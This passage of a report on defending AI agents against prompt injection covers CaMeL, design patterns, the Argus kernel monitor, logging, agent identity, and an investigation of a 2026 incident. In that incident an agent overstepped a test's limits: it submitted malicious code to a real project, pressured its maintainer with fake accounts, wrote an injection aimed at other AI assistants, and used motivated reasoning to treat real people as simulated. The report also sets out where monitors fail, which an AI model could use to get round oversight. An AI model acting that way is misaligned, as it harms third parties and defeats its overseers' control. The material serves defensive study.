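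No one has proved that CaMeL's tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues found ways private information could escape it, and CaMeL's designers called a formal treatment a crucial direction for further work. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, an early outside critique from 2025, attributed part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features are hard to analyse in advance. Garby and colleagues instead built a small programming language for agents and proved, with a computer checking each step, that its tracking keeps secrets from reaching public outputs. Like most proofs of this kind, theirs does not rule out some leakage through whether a program finishes.

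### How many tasks CaMeL completes

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers found a much larger drop in task completion.

| Test | Model | Comparison system | Tasks completed by the comparison system | Tasks completed by CaMeL with policies |
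|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 96 tasks | GPT-5.2 | Undefended agent | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, 16 banking tasks | GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, 16 banking tasks | MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL without policies | 70.8% | 37.5% |

The banking figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 tasks, each repeated three times. Choi and colleagues used CaMeL's strictest tracking and extended its policies to the agent's final answer, which probably blocked more legitimate work. They also used different models, so it is unclear why the results fall so far below the original 77%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that CaMeL reduced usefulness. It tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that adapted to each defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it lost the most usefulness on four of the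 five models.

Whether the policies are worth using depends on the attack. Garby and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard injections. The attacker succeeded in 5 of the 622 completed runs under attack with the policies off, and in none of 588 with them on. The division between the models had already stopped nearly all the attacks. The policies stopped the rest, but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. These attacks were also weak. In the test by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 resisted almost all of AgentDojo's standard injections with no added defence.

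Choi and colleagues also tried 108 attacks that planted false data instead of instructions, as the dealer does with his address. These succeeded 49.1% of the time against the undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies. With policies and normal tracking, the rate was still 23.1%, because of the bug that dropped labels. Strict tracking, which also records when a value influences a result indirectly, stopped every attack. A company worried about false addresses and account numbers therefore needs to use the policies and test that labels aren't dropped.

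### The same request under simpler rules

A developer can limit a misled agent without building all of CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six design patterns for agents that handle a narrower range of tasks. All six are meant to stop untrusted text from triggering any harmful action after the agent has read it. The table applies each pattern to Maria's request.

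| Pattern | How the agent would handle the request | What the dealer could still do through the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | It picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. It cannot read the notes, so Maria has to name the recipient | Nothing |
| Plan, then execute | It commits to opening the notes and sending one email before it reads anything | Supply a wrong address |
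| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns only an address, and a later step combines the answers | Supply a wrong address, but not affect how the agent reads other documents |
| Dual LLM | The planning model passes the address along by name without seeing it | Supply a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Supply a wrong address, unless a policy stops it |
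| Context minimisation | It removes Maria's own words from the context once it has turned them into an action | Supply a wrong address, because this pattern guards against hostile text in the request itself |

Under most of the patterns, the agent could still use the wrong address because Maria's request makes the recipient depend on the notes. If she typed Lena's address herself, an agent that plans first would fix the recipient before reading anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an assistant emails the day's schedule to a named manager. Hostile calendar entries could change the content of that email but not its recipient. Asking the user to supply a single important value may be the easiest way to protect it.

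Meta's Agents Rule of Two is simpler still. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. Maria's request needs all three, because the assistant reads the shared notes, opens a confidential report and sends an email.

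Maria could split the job into two sessions. In the first, the assistant would read the notes and show her the address, without access to the report or any way to send anything. Once she had checked the address, a new session could send the report without opening the notes. According to a summary of the rule by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, an agent that needs all three properties at once should work under supervision, for example with human approval. The rule is easy to check before an agent goes into use, but it aims only to avoid the most serious consequences. An assistant that reads the notes and a private file but cannot send anything could still give Maria a misleading answer.

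The privilege rule that David C cites would stop the assistant once it opened the shared notes, because its privileges would drop to those of the dealer, who cannot open the cost report. If only Maria and Tom could edit the notes, the assistant could finish the job. The rule therefore requires an accurate list of who can edit each document.

CaMeL applies much the same idea to only part of the system. The reading model handles the dealer's text and has no privileges, while the planning model keeps Maria's privileges because it reads only her words. CaMeL can therefore complete some tasks that the privilege rule would stop, but it also needs a policy for the values that pass between the two models.

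### Lost usefulness

The most common objection to isolating a model from outside content is that many requests can't be planned without that content. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave unspecified. "Change my address to 12 Mill Lane" specifies everything. "Pay this bill" specifies the action, but the amount and recipient have to come from a document. "Do everything on my to-do list" doesn't specify even the actions, so a planning model can't plan them without reading the list.

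Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, a standard attack succeeded in 83% of cases where the user left the action open, compared with 55% and 36% for the other two kinds of request. Isolation therefore reduces usefulness most on the tasks where an unprotected agent is easiest to hijack.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen face a similar difficulty, because they normally look at the screen before each step. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for these agents by having the planning model write a branch for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. The resulting plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, against about 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks.

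It also exposed a gap in protection. An attacker could use a fake button to steer the agent into a branch that the planning model had written for a harmless purpose. A policy can describe a safe email but not a safe click, because the same click might close a banner or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues could only add checks that make such attacks harder.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that the usual comparison exaggerates how much isolation reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete. Researchers allow an isolated agent no human approvals, so any task that needs one counts as failed, but they score an undefended agent as though a person had approved everything it did. Many real agents already ask before important actions, so Kolluri and colleagues measure the share of tasks an agent completes with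 at most *k* approvals each.

They tested this approach on FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. Basic tracking reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 compared with an agent that asked before every important action, without completing fewer tasks. A version whose planning model knew the policies reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. The reply is convincing for a company whose agent would otherwise ask every time, but less so for people who now let an agent work without asking.

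Other designs relax the isolation. FIDES lets the planning model look at outside content but restricts what the agent may do afterwards. *APPA* (2026) lets a standard agent create an isolated branch only when it needs one. In Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, the planning model can endorse a particular outside value by stating in its program, before reading anything, that it will trust that value. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs under attack.

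In both cases, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Maria's request carries the same risk, because the dealer could receive the report if the plan endorsed whatever address the notes contained. Endorsement restores usefulness by accepting a risk at a chosen point in the program, which a reviewer can at least find.

Isolation also makes an agent slower and more expensive to run. Wang and colleagues found that defences which control an agent's actions could as much as triple its computing costs.

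### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide which calls to each tool are safe. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is uneasy about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Maria would probably depend on rules from the company that sold her the assistant, which wouldn't know which suppliers may see her costs. Qu and colleagues add that writing a policy for each tool becomes impractical when users can install many tools from strangers.

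Some tools are also too general for a simple policy. Cline's issue-sorting agent could run shell commands, and a single command can read a file, change it and send it somewhere. *Flowsh* (2026) extends data tracking into the shell, but warns that people find complex rule sets hard to configure correctly, so a more expressive policy language may lead to new mistakes.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that two general policies are enough for most practical cases. One allows an important action only if no untrusted content influenced the decision to take it or the values that matter. The other lets data leave only if every recipient is already allowed to read it. An organisation with accurate sharing permissions on its files has much of the information the second policy needs, but the policy will also enforce any outdated permissions.

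Nikolaou and colleagues make policies easier to use by checking the plan before the interpreter runs it. Their system translates the plan into a simplified form that covers every path it could take, and looks for a path that violates a policy. If it finds one, it reports the path to the planning model, which can try again. For Maria's request, the check could show that the recipient's address would come from the notes, and the planning model might add a step that looks Lena up in the contacts.

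This approach can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval", which are hard to express as CaMeL's checks on single calls. The simplified model may reject some safe plans, and it cannot check values known only when the program runs, so CaMeL's ordinary checks are still necessary for those. If a language model translates a written rule into formal logic, someone also has to confirm that the translation matches what the rule's author intended.

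### Approvals that people stop reading

When a policy does not allow a call, CaMeL's interpreter can ask the user to approve it. If it asks too often, the user may approve everything. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Experience does not fully prevent such mistakes. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

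According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an agent whose user approves everything as a formality has more autonomy in practice than its rules state. The paper recommends measuring how long people take to decide and how often they edit or reject a proposal. An organisation can also mix deliberately wrong proposals in with real ones and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as it blocks those actions before they take effect. Without such evidence, the organisation should not assume that human approval would stop an attack.

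Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing if the request is misleading. Choi and colleagues tested coding agents that asked for confirmation before a harmful step. The agents had already accepted false data, so the reasoning they showed the user made the step look safe. A fooled model should therefore not write the explanation a person relies on to catch the mistake.

CaMeL has an advantage here because the interpreter holds the facts and can present them without a model's help. The question "Send this email?" gives Maria little information. She could judge much better if she were told that the assistant is about to send the cost report to an address from the meeting notes, that four people can edit those notes, and that the address is not in her contacts.

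Asking the user fewer questions also helps. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, where an agent could ask the user to approve each action or to endorse the email once. A single question is more likely to get the user's full attention, but a careless "yes" then authorises all ten actions. The team chose not to offer a blanket approval for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient.

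### Content that changes a judgement

CaMeL does not prevent judgement manipulation. Suppose Maria asks the agent to email Tom a summary of the meeting notes, and the dealer has added a paragraph to the notes claiming that everyone preferred his offer. Tom has permission to read everything in the notes, so the interpreter allows the email, and Tom receives a summary suggesting that the firm has all but chosen the dealer. A policy against emailing text from untrusted sources would block any summary of notes containing such text.

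Qu and colleagues rate existing defences on whether they keep outsiders' instructions out, control where data goes, protect the agent's judgement and confine the tools. They give CaMeL full marks for instructions and data flow, and none for judgement or tools. The full marks are fair to the design if its assumptions hold, but the bug that Choi and colleagues found and the missing proof are reasons not to extend them to every implementation. The mark for tools is also fair, because if a third-party email tool secretly copied each message to its maker, the interpreter would detect only a permitted call.

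One objection to their standard is that no practical system could fully meet it. Qu and colleagues compare the standard to proofs that a whole program is correct, which are still out of reach for most large software but give engineers a target. That is a good reason for researchers to use the standard when comparing defences, but it does not help Maria decide whether to trust today's summary.

Some measures can limit the damage in particular cases. If Maria wanted to compare several suppliers, a map-reduce design could have a separate model assess each offer. The dealer could still exaggerate his own merits, but he could not influence the assessment of a competitor's offer. For the meeting summary, the software could show Tom who wrote each passage it drew on, if the notes record this.

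According to Garby and colleagues, all defences that track where data comes from share a limit. CaMeL, Randori and two similar systems failed on the same few cases, such as the instruction to make whatever payment a document specifies. Tracking can show that a bank account number came from an invoice the user asked the agent to pay, but not that the invoice is genuine, so someone has to compare the invoice with the original order before the agent pays.

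## Monitoring an agent for signs that it has been misled

CaMeL blocks tool calls that break its policies, but not harmful calls that the policies allow. A company that wants to notice those calls has to monitor what its agents do, and the usual signs of an intrusion will be missing. Conventional security software looks for malicious programs, stolen passwords and accounts that open files without permission. Suppose the vegetable dealer's message leads Maria's assistant to send him the price list. The account is valid, Maria has allowed the assistant to read her files and send email, and no malicious program runs. The only suspicious fact is that the assistant's action doesn't match Maria's request for a summary of her inbox.

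The same email would have been proper if Maria had asked for it. A monitor therefore needs a record of what the user requested as well as what the agent did, but an ordinary mail log contains only the email.

### Comparing actions with the request

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a monitor that makes this comparison by observing the agent from the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. An agent's effects on its computer therefore go through system calls, whatever model it uses and however an attacker words an instruction. Argus uses eBPF, a Linux feature for attaching small programs to the kernel, so a company can add it without changing the agent.

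Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project folder. A file in the folder contains an instruction to upload the developer's cloud password to an outside server. Argus would handle the task like this:

1. It captures the request. It accepts only text that the developer supplied directly, for example by typing it, so nothing in a file can become part of the request.
2. It works out permissions. A language model that sees only the request lists the files and servers it names and what the developer wants done with each. Ordinary software then discards any entry that the request's own words don't support. A request to summarise a report, for example, gives permission to read the report but not to delete it. The agent may also change files in its working folder and use sites that the company has approved in advance.
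3. It follows the agent and every program the agent starts. The agent can read files, and create or edit them inside the folder, without waiting. If a program reads the cloud password, Argus marks that program, and the mark spreads to any program that receives data from it.
4. It holds risky operations until it finds a permission for them. These include sending data and deleting files that existed before the task began, even inside the project folder. If there is none, another language model judges whether the task needs the operation. Argus lets the operation proceed only if that model approves with a confidence of at least 0.7.
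5. If the answer is no, Argus ends the program that tried to upload the password. The agent sees that a command failed and can carry on with the test. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the whole session.

Like CaMeL, Argus treats only the user's words as a source of authority, but it lets the agent change its plans as it reads.

### What the tests found

Kashyap and colleagues gave a coding agent 126 tasks that contained an attack and 43 harmless ones. The agent ran real commands on a virtual machine. They tried four models and ran each scenario five times. An attack counted as successful if it left a particular trace, such as a certain file, in at least one run, whether or not Argus had raised an alarm.

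With Argus, attacks reportedly failed in 61.1% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the model. These figures include attacks that the model refused without any help, so they overstate what Argus contributed. The table shows the effect of adding Argus in the 90 scenarios that make up the benchmark's six main groups of indirect injection. The false alarm figures cover all 43 harmless tasks.

| Model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
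|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90 of 90 | 32 of 90 | 0 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 2 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57 of 90 | 38 of 90 | 12 of 43 |

Argus stopped about two thirds of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, half of those that worked on Sonnet, and a third of those that worked on GLM. Opus resisted 84 of the 90 attacks without Argus. Newer versions have replaced all four models.

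Argus worked much better against some kinds of attack than others. With GPT-5.1, every attack meant to make the agent run the attacker's commands succeeded without Argus, and none did with it. But when the instruction was in a web page, a file or a search result, 27 to 33 of the 45 attacks succeeded against each of the three weaker models despite Argus. Legitimate tasks also involve opening pages, reading files and sending search queries, so their system calls look much the same as those in an attack, and Argus has to rely on a language model's judgement.

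Argus used the same settings throughout, so the difference in false alarms comes from how the models worked. GLM set off an alarm on all five harmless web tasks. Kashyap and colleagues attribute such alarms to addresses the agent finds during a task, which are hard to distinguish from ones an attacker has planted. GLM still completed 97.6% of its tasks, compared with 98.4% without Argus, because it usually lost only one command to a false alarm, not the whole session. The two models with no false alarms may still produce some, since a result of 0 in 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

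The researchers report only one delay, the 21 milliseconds Argus takes to attach itself to an agent. They don't report how long a held action waits for a verdict. That wait could be much longer when a language model gives the verdict, and a company would need to measure it before using Argus on work where seconds matter.

The Argus paper also compares Argus with other defences on GPT-5.1. With CaMeL, attacks failed in 54.8% of scenarios and the agent completed 77.0% of its tasks, against 98.2% with Argus. A classifier that screened documents before the agent read them stopped only 22.2% of attacks and raised false alarms on 20.9% of harmless tasks. CaMeL has done better elsewhere. The team that built Argus also built this benchmark, in which agents work through shell commands, and it is hard to write simple policies for those commands.

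### What the operating system cannot show

Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that succeed entirely through permitted operations, such as writing incorrect content to a file the user asked the agent to edit. If the dealer got Maria's assistant to enter the wrong guest count in her order sheet, the edit would look the same at the kernel level as any other permitted change to a permitted file. Argus cannot check whether the number is right, because that depends on what the client wrote.

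Work done through remote services is also hard to judge from the kernel. If Maria's assistant sends mail through an online provider, an email to Tom and an email to the dealer may both look like connections to the same company. The software that carries out the assistant's tool calls has access to the recipient and the attachment, so monitoring there would catch things that Argus misses. But Argus can observe what a command did to the computer, which may differ from what the tool call described.

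Argus also can't follow a task that passes between separate agents, because it traces only the programs that descend from one agent. It doesn't cover agents that work inside a web browser either, since system calls reveal little about what happens on a page.

### What to record, and what the records cost

David C advises companies to decide what normal operation looks like and what an attacker might want, and then to log enough to recognise suspicious activity. That may include the model's full input and output and its calls to tools and other software. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failures may reveal the attempt early.

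Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants two further items: a record of where an agent's prompts and data came from, and a separate identity for each agent. Together with the user's request, these would give Maria's firm a record like this.

| What to record | What it helps to establish | Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
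| The user's request | Whether the action matches the task | She asked for a summary of her inbox |
| The model's full input and output | What the agent had read before it acted | The dealer's message was in the context |
| Tool calls and the values in them | What the agent did | It emailed the price list to an unfamiliar address |
| Failed and refused calls | Whether somebody may have been refining an attack | The mail software had refused two similar emails that week |
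| The source of each piece of content | Who could have influenced the action | The dealer had sent the message |
| The identity that acted | Which agent acted, and for whom | The assistant acted for Maria |

The software around the model should record the agent's actions. A hijacked agent may conceal what it did, as many did in Gray Swan's contest, so its own account is poor evidence. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), asks for tamper-proof, readable evidence of every meaningful action, so that a company can reconstruct an outcome without relying on the model's account. Customers of a hosted assistant, such as Microsoft's own Copilot, can't meet that standard alone because the provider holds much of the evidence.

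Keeping the model's full input creates serious privacy risks. An email assistant's log becomes a second copy of the mailbox, including messages from clients who never agreed to be logged, and the people who run the monitoring may be able to read it. Users also tell assistants about their health, colleagues and plans. Two NIST identity specialists write in *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, that software credentials such as access keys and tokens often lie unprotected in logs. Anyone who broke into the log could use them to get into other systems.

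A company can reduce this privacy risk by removing passwords before it stores anything, restricting who can read the full text, and deleting that text sooner than the rest of the record. A list of tool calls, sources and times reveals much less about people than the messages do. But early deletion can remove evidence needed for an investigation. In Faizan's example of a poisoned memory, the false travel advice resurfaces after a month. If the company had deleted the full inputs after a week, it would know which page the false entry came from but perhaps not what the page had said. The retention period for full inputs should therefore depend on whether the agent has a long-term memory.

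### One million actions a day

Even with a good record of an agent's actions, a security team needs a detector to pick out which ones to look at. Because hostile actions are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate detector will be false.

A hypothetical company's agents perform one million actions a day, of which 100 serve an attacker. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

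| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or about one in 106. If *b* is the share of actions that are hostile, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of legitimate actions that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

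*bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

At five minutes each, checking every alert would take 841 hours, a day's work for about 105 people. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five real alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would help far more, because nearly half of the remaining 195 or so alerts would be real. If there were only one hostile action a day, the original detector would produce more than 10,000 false alarms for each attack it caught.

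Blocking every flagged action would not solve the problem either. If a legitimate task takes 50 actions and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would interrupt about 40% of such tasks at least once. That may be acceptable if the agent can find another way to finish, as with Argus, but not if each interruption ends the task.

The company can do better by choosing which actions to check. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions send data to a recipient the company has never dealt with, and 80 of the 100 hostile actions are among them. If the detector is equally accurate on these, it will flag 76 hostile actions and about 99 legitimate ones. About 43% of the alerts would then be real, and two people could review them all in a day. The software could hold the flagged messages until someone has reviewed them, though this would delay some legitimate mail.

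Automatic blocking suits actions that would do serious or permanent damage and that agents rarely need, such as deleting a customer database. If a plain rule can describe the dangerous case, such as a payment above a set limit, the company doesn't need a detector. It can log most other flagged actions and look for patterns later. If forty agents did something unusual soon after reading the same email, that would be much stronger evidence that they had been misled than any single alert, but the team could only notice the pattern if the log recorded the source of what each agent read.

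The 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate in this example are optimistic. Argus let through far more than 5% of attacks on three of its four models. Its false alarm rates can't be used directly in the calculation because they count whole tasks, and 43 tasks are too few to tell a rate of 1% from one of 5%. A company would have to run a detector on its own agents' ordinary work, without letting it block anything, to learn how many alerts to expect.

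### Is a misled agent like an insider?

Many companies already watch for employees who misuse their access or fall for a trick, and two large AI companies recommend applying that experience to agents.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, and the employer expects some of the lies to work, so it uses ordinary software to limit how much a worker can refund. According to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks on agents increasingly resemble blunt commands less than they do social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away money or access. To catch such an attack, a filter on incoming text has to do something close to detecting a lie, often without enough information about the situation.

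OpenAI concludes that a defence should concentrate on the point where deception would cause harm. An attacker needs what OpenAI calls a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. ChatGPT's Safe Url feature monitors one such sink. It is designed to detect when a web request would pass information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Like the check on new recipients in the invented company, this narrows monitoring to a small group of risky actions.

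Nadella reaches a similar position by treating models as an insider risk. A model need not be malicious to pose this risk, because anyone capable who has access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies should therefore give a model an identity, limit its privileges, log its activity and contain it, as they do with staff. The controls have to be outside the model, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Nadella accepts that models can test and check each other, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque model watching another. This objection partly applies to Argus, because a language model decides its hardest cases, but people can still inspect its fixed rules and records. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November.

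Comparing an agent to a new bookkeeper is most useful for deciding how much power the agent should have. A firm doesn't let a new bookkeeper make unlimited payments, however bright they are, and it can apply the same limit to an agent without first solving prompt injection.

The comparison with insider risk works less well as a guide to detection. Insider-risk programmes look for people with a motive, such as a grievance or debts, and for changes in their habits. An agent has no debts, and its habits are a poor baseline because its work changes with every request. It may also go wrong within seconds of reading a single email and behave normally in the next session. A year of faultless work is some reason to trust a bookkeeper, but it is weak evidence of how an agent will respond to a hostile message unlike any it has processed.

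Several of the usual safeguards for human employees have no equivalent for agents. The threat of dismissal deters some dishonest employees, and an employee deceived by a caller can explain afterwards what the caller said. An agent's explanation is generated by the same model, which may still have the attacker's words in its context. A suspicious bookkeeper can also phone a supplier before changing its bank details, but an agent can make such a check only if its developer has given it a way to do so.

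OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved and called it "much like scams and social engineering on the web", as Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called this comparison misleading. The objection has merit if the comparison implies that the two problems have the same cause. People can be fooled even when they know who is speaking to them, while a model may fail to separate its user's words from a stranger's. Training staff to be sceptical addresses the human weakness, but model training has only a partial equivalent.

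The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants users to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Nadella wants systems that let people trust the model as little as possible. His aim is the safer basis for planning monitoring, because a monitor is needed only when trust in the agent turns out to be misplaced.

### Giving each agent an identity

An employee normally has a personal account, so a log can show who did what, but agents often don't have accounts of their own. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their passwords, or run agents on their own computers with all of the user's access rights. If Maria's assistant logs in as Maria, the mail provider's records will show that she sent the price list herself. Neither a monitor nor an investigator could separate her actions from the assistant's.

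The August post recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The credentials should be short-lived and narrow in purpose, since anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it. Cline's attacker used a long-lived token to publish the tampered release. Companies can already do much of this for their own agents with existing standards. It is harder for consumers, whose banks and shops may be unable to tell an agent from its owner, and work on credentials for their agents is at an early stage.

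A separate identity for Maria's assistant would show that the assistant sent the price list on her behalf, but not that the dealer's message caused it to do so. To find that cause, someone would still need the record of what the assistant had read.

NIST has not yet finished its guidance on agents. Early in 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative through CAISI, the government body that helped design Gray Swan's contest. The initiative is meant to support industry-developed standards for secure agents that can work together. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* describes a request for information, open from 12 January to 9 March, on threats including indirect prompt injection and on ways to constrain and monitor agents. The responses will inform voluntary guidelines.

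The identity work is a separate NIST project. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, proposed to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents, and was open for comment until 2 April. The August post drew on those comments and outlined plans for an online collection of resources and formal publications. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. None of this is binding, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand from suppliers.

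The project's first phase covers agents that a company runs itself. Hogan Lovells reports that this phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, though later phases may include them. If the dealer started using his own agent to write to Maria's assistant, her firm would have no NIST method for identifying whose agent it was.

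## Investigating, containing and undoing an agent incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could not get in and turned to a real, unrelated software project on GitHub. AISI's investigation of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model submitted a malicious code change, created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it, and wrote a prompt injection aimed at other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the change, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI (2026) states in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

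No outside content redirected the model. None of the published accounts describes a planted instruction, and Mythos 5 found the project itself by searching GitHub for words related to its task. The Record reported that no person told it to attack anyone. The case is still relevant to hijacked agents, because someone who discovers that an agent did something nobody requested doesn't know at first whether an outsider caused it. AISI's method for finding out works whether or not one did.

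AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also turned off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. Counting other models too, AISI found 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

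The test was also faulty. Cyber Daily reports that AISI gave the agents tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed them towards more extreme methods. The testers hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering because they hadn't thought it necessary with models trained to behave well. AISI could correct these mistakes without understanding the model, but the mistakes don't explain why Mythos 5 treated a stranger as a legitimate target.

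### Replaying the incident with different facts

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and described them as simulated characters in the exercise, so it might have made an honest mistake about who was real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the information the model had and letting it continue.

An agent on a long task eventually fills its context, so the software around it replaces the history with a summary. This is called compaction. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and changed misleading words such as "personas" to neutral ones such as "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the agent was on the live internet. Starting from each version of the summary, they either let the model resume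 its task for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the maintainer. A simulator generated the results of the model's tool calls, so no replay touched the internet.

| What the investigators did | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added all 16 clarifications and let it resume | It continued the attack in all 25 replays |
| Added clarifications and asked about the attack | With about four or more, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope |
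| Added all 16, plus a section ordering it not to attack | It continued in 3 of 25 replays |
| Asked again after every turn of a continuing attack | The longer the attack had gone on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated |
| Told it to investigate the maintainer and report back | It concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated |

The first two results are strong evidence against an honest mistake. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have made the attack less common, but the clarifications changed the model's answers without changing its actions.

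A direct order worked much better than the facts, and the model stopped in 22 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate of disobedience could be from about 3% to 31%. The order was also in the summary, whereas a company would normally put it in the system prompt or the user's request, where the model might give it more weight.

The investigators also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 cited a file of notes for Anthropic's coding agent in the project's folder in 90% of its answers, although many human developers keep one. In 12% it cited dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although the year was 2026. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. This conclusion became more common as the attack went on, and new evidence doesn't seem to explain why. Another model,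 Claude Opus 5, reviewed the tool results and judged that they pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards a link in only one.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reasoned their way to whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. Anthropic's assessment was also severe. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the conduct as overreach and dishonesty. The two organisations shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate investigations would give. METR, an outside evaluation organisation, is to carry out an independent review.

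Replays with other models showed that the problem went beyond Mythos 5. Across ten models, 42% of the replays ended with the model continuing the attack or preparing to, though Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The investigators then wrote 100 new security challenges with different details. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models each did so in at most 8%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a statement that the tool results were made up.

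### Why investigators replay instead of debugging

Mythos 5 gave the right answer when questioned but continued the attack when working. A programmer can trace an ordinary bug to a line of code, but nobody can yet read the reason for this behaviour directly from the billions of numbers inside the model. An investigator can instead change one part of the input, run the model many times and count the results.

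Suppose Maria finds that her assistant has emailed the draft price list to the vegetable dealer. An investigator could replay that morning 50 times with the dealer's message in the inbox and 50 times without it. If the assistant sends the list in 20 of the runs with the message and none of the runs without it, the message was a cause. If it sends the list equally often in both, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in Maria's own request or in a saved note.

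Investigators need to replay a suspect message many times because a model's output varies. If the message misleads the assistant 2% of the time, it takes 149 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing that happen at least once. A few replays in which nothing goes wrong therefore don't show that the message is harmless.

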